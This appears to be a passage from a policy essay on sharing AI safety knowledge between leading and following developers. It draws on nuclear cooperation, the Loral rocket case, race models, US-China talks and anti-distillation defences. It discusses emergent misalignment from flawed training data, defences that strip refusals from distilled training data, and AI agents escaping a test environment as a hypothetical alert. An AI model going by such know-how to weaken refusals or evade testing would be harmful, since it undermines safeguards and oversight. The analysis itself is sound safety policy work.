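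The Chinese and American engineers also had some earlier contact. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. He calls China "eager to learn". The Chinese and American weapons laboratories, though, had a much shorter relationship than the American and Russian laboratories did.

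It is also possible that governments let engineers meet because they have already decided to share, and four cases can't rule this out. The cases are still good evidence that a public account is enough for a simple precaution, and weaker evidence that a complex one requires years of contact.

Such contact can continue even when relations between governments are bad. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between Stanford and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, some of it on protection against terrorists. NTI, an American non-profit, says official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down. Even so, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together outside Beijing in July 2026.

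### When safety help also builds capability

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying an American-built satellite veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths. Insurers would not cover later launches without an independent review, so the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, led a committee that included engineers from its rival Hughes.

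Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The reviewers doubted this and pointed to another part, where the Chinese later found the fault. Loral sent the committee's report to China without an export licence. The US government objected because ballistic missiles use similar guidance technology, and advice on finding a fault in a rocket can make a missile more reliable. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on compliance. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million the next year, in a case that also covered an earlier rocket failure.

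From late 1996 to 2009, Long March rockets flew more than 70 missions in a row without a failure. China had also reformed its own quality control, so nobody can say how much the American advice contributed. The rockets' greater reliability made people living under the flight path safer, and it would also have been useful to China's missile forces.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) identifies three ways in which AI safety help can have the same double effect:

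- Some methods serve both purposes directly. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, and can use them just as easily to train it to repeat a government's ideology.
- Developers can turn a test into training material. A set of tasks that measures hacking ability can also teach a model to hack.
- Safety research can produce ideas for better models. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

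RAND acknowledges the objection that China's researchers will probably discover most of these things themselves, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter.

The Loral case also gives originators a reason to keep quiet even when they would like to help, because their lawyers can't easily tell which explanations of a failure count as illegal technical assistance. A government that wants followers to learn could publish a list of the safety subjects that companies may discuss freely, with examples.

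### Safer technology and riskier use

American officials had another reason to withhold locks from Pakistan. They feared that better control over its warheads would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND compares this to giving someone seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage them to drive faster.

This could happen with AI. Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to write 100,000 prescriptions a month, and the agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000, or ten a month. Advice from the originator halves the error rate. Reassured, the group triples its use of the agent, which now makes 15 dangerous errors a month. Whether patients are worse off depends on who would otherwise have written the extra 200,000 prescriptions. If doctors would have written them and made more than five dangerous errors, patients are better off.

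Economists have modeled whether companies in a technology race will take the time to be safe when a rival might get ahead. Their models don't directly cover the sharing of safety knowledge, but some of the results are relevant to it.

The best-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), appears in restated form in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each company picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Less safety means more speed, and the winner's level is the probability that it avoids a disaster that would destroy everything of value. For two companies, one company's expected payoff is:

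$$E = P\,s_1 + (1-P)(1-e)\,s_2$$

Here $P$ is the company's chance of winning, $s_1$ is its own safety and $s_2$ is its rival's. The term $e$ measures how much the company minds losing. At 0 the company doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

An originator can therefore gain by making its rival safer. Suppose $P$ is 0.5, both safety levels are 0.8 and $e$ is 0.4. The originator's payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.64. If it passes on knowledge that raises the rival's safety to 0.9, its payoff rises to 0.67. Helping would leave the originator worse off only if it also raised the rival's chance of winning above about 62%. But if $e$ is 1, the originator gains nothing from a safer rival, and some officials in Washington and Beijing may see the race this way. The calculation also holds the originator's own safety fixed, while in practice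 the originator might take less care in order to stay ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more direct reason to share safety knowledge. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and both face a common disaster once the more advanced one passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, as safety research might. The firms always race if it rises slowly and the other stakes are low, and always pace themselves if it rises quickly and those stakes are high. Anything that speeds up safety knowledge for the whole industry should therefore favour restraint, presumably because a firm that waits can soon move ahead safely. However, the model gives both firms the same threshold, while a real follower may be well behind on safety.

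Models of AI competition give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, because a company that is narrowly behind can see that slightly reducing safety would let it win. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise assumes that each firm can see at once when the other stops, and that each trusts the other to be rational. The results differ partly because Armstrong's companies choose once, whereas firms in the newer models can respond to each other over time. An originator can avoid some of the risk of openness by explaining how a safeguard works without disclosing how capable its unreleased AI models are.

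Safety knowledge doesn't remove the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces that pressure to impatience for future gains, the contest itself, and harm that falls on others. A better safety method doesn't directly change any of these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race game in which players' position influenced how often they chose unsafe development, while their general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict it. Followers are behind by definition, so some will need the incentives discussed earlier as well as safety knowledge.

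### What to publish, practise together or withhold

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | How to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| A paper can carry it | Training methods, public test sets, the practice of testing a model with its refusals removed | Publish the code, settings and failed attempts |
| It needs joint work | Threat models, judging borderline results, deciding when a threshold is out of date | Staff from both developers work through the same cases |
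| It is too sensitive to share | Working jailbreaks, questions about making weapons, the exact design of a filter | An independent tester uses it and reports only the general result |

Followers can learn about safety from published methods, as they could from McNaughton's speech. For example, a follower can learn from a paper that it should test its model on situations unlike its training examples. The main drawback of publishing is that it reduces the originator's lead. Since a follower may train on a published test set, originators can release half the questions and leave the rest with a government institute.

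Testers need to discuss borderline results with each other. Suppose a model explains how a toxin damages cells but refuses to say how to make it. One tester may call this a good answer, while another may think it already gives part of the instructions. Testers from the originator and the follower could grade the same 100 answers separately, discuss where their grades differ, and then grade 100 new ones. If they agree more often the second time, the follower has probably learned some of the originator's judgement, or vice versa. They can practise on moderately risky subjects, such as picking locks, before anyone decides whether to discuss weapons.

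Experts can use sensitive knowledge to help a follower without disclosing it. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their plans to American weapons experts, who told them whether they were on the right track. The Americans called this negative guidance. A testing institute could likewise tell a follower that its filter fails on questions about one class of chemicals, without revealing the questions. Repeated answers like this can gradually give away the sensitive knowledge, so the institute would have to limit how many it gave.

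RAND thinks the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on subjects such as incident reporting, risk management and agreed limits on dangerous behaviour. It also says Americans could learn from China, whose three regulations on AI systems at the time all required some form of incident reporting. Limiting cooperation to these subjects is safer for protecting secrets, but by Ding's reasoning it would leave out much of the judgement that followers find hardest to acquire. RAND partly addresses this by recommending contact between experts now, so that they can do more together later if governments allow it.

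Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for technical subjects on which rivals could cooperate with less risk. They suggested shared protocols and ways to verify that another country is keeping an AI agreement. Working on either would give Chinese and American engineers a reason to meet regularly without discussing how to build a stronger model.

### What companies and governments are sharing

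In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement was mostly among originators. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and xAI were not members.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by running their own safety tests on each other's models and publishing the results. This can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, because the other company's staff choose different questions. Followers would gain a lot from doing the same, even with another follower.

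The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can adopt controls like these without learning why another company's controls failed.

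Government institutes from countries including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States have tested models together since 2024. In 2025 they tested in several languages whether AI agents leaked private data or helped with fraud and hacking. They had to agree on what counted as a failure, which written instructions rarely settle. China was not a member of their network, but Chinese and American researchers met in Singapore in April 2025 at a conference that produced a shared list of safety research priorities.

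Official talks between the United States and China began badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Quartz (2026) reported that by July 2026 China was asking for technical engagement instead of political talks.

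That September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

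A government can learn from an alert that another country's AI agents have escaped a test environment, but it won't learn how to build a better environment unless the engineers who investigated can talk to each other afterwards. Deciding who can join that follow-up call therefore matters as much in negotiations as setting the threshold for an alert.

Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite their mistrust. Some of that mistrust is reasonable. Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, and may hold back for the same reason Pakistan did.

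### Defences that alter the lesson

While governments discuss sharing safety knowledge, American companies are trying to make their models harder to learn from. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This can include giving shallower reasoning or sending requests to a weaker model, according to the news site CyberInsider.

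Researchers have mainly judged such defences by how much they reduce the student's accuracy. Their effect on the student's safety must largely be inferred from how the defences work.

Some defences make the student less capable. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines one that steers the teacher towards words that are less useful for training. At a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, to below its level before distillation. A weaker student would be less useful to a hacker, but it would also make more mistakes for ordinary customers, who may not know that anyone altered its training data.

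*DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates a cruder method, which replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of the teacher's answers with plausible wrong ones. A follower can catch many wrong answers in mathematics and coding with automatic checks, and CyberInsider says the accused companies do look for degraded answers. A follower would have much more trouble catching bad medical advice or poor judgement about a dangerous request, so the errors most likely to survive are those that matter for safety.

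Wrong answers could also affect behaviour in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. All of that training data was flawed, so a student trained on a few wrong answers among millions of good ones may not change in this way, but the experiment is a good reason to test for it.

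Another defence could weaken refusals as a direct result of its mathematics. *The Distillation Game* (2026) proposes mixing the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student, a stand-in for the follower's model. In simplified form, the mixed probability of a word $v$ is:

$$r(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1-a}\,q(v)^{a}}{\sum_{w} p(w)^{1-a}\,q(w)^{a}}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability, $q$ is the proxy's, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the proxy's weight. The sum is over all possible words $w$. The mixture suppresses answers that have a much higher probability under the teacher than under the proxy, because a student could learn the most from them.

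A refusal can be one of those answers. In the earlier ransomware example, the teacher gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.2, and the student gave them 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, the mixture gives each word a probability of about 0.44. The defence would remove much of the teacher's caution from the training data, and might help a criminal who had been mistaken for a distiller. An originator can prevent this by leaving the defence off whenever a request is dangerous.

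Sending requests to a weaker model is similarly risky if that model is less careful. Shorter reasoning may leave out the teacher model's explanation of why a request is dangerous, so a student model could copy the refusal without learning the reason for it.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of the teacher's text but keeps the answers correct. It switches on only after the system has flagged a user. Correct answers don't guarantee a safe student, since Budathoki and colleagues showed that prompt format alone can affect how many refusals remain. Before using the defence, an originator could test its effect on safety by training a small model on the altered text and measuring its refusals.

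Mistaken flags could also damage safety research. An outside evaluator may send thousands of automated prompts from a new account, which looks a lot like distillation. If the company secretly degrades its answers, the evaluator will publish wrong results about the model. Companies should therefore register evaluators and guarantee them unaltered answers. Closing a suspected distiller's account is safer than falsifying the answers, although the distiller may open another.

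Secret alterations also make it harder for followers to trust originators on safety. A company that knows a rival has given it wrong answers may reasonably suspect that the rival's free test set has wrong answers too. Originators that want followers to use their safety material can give it to an independent institute to check and publish, and promise not to tamper with anything released that way.
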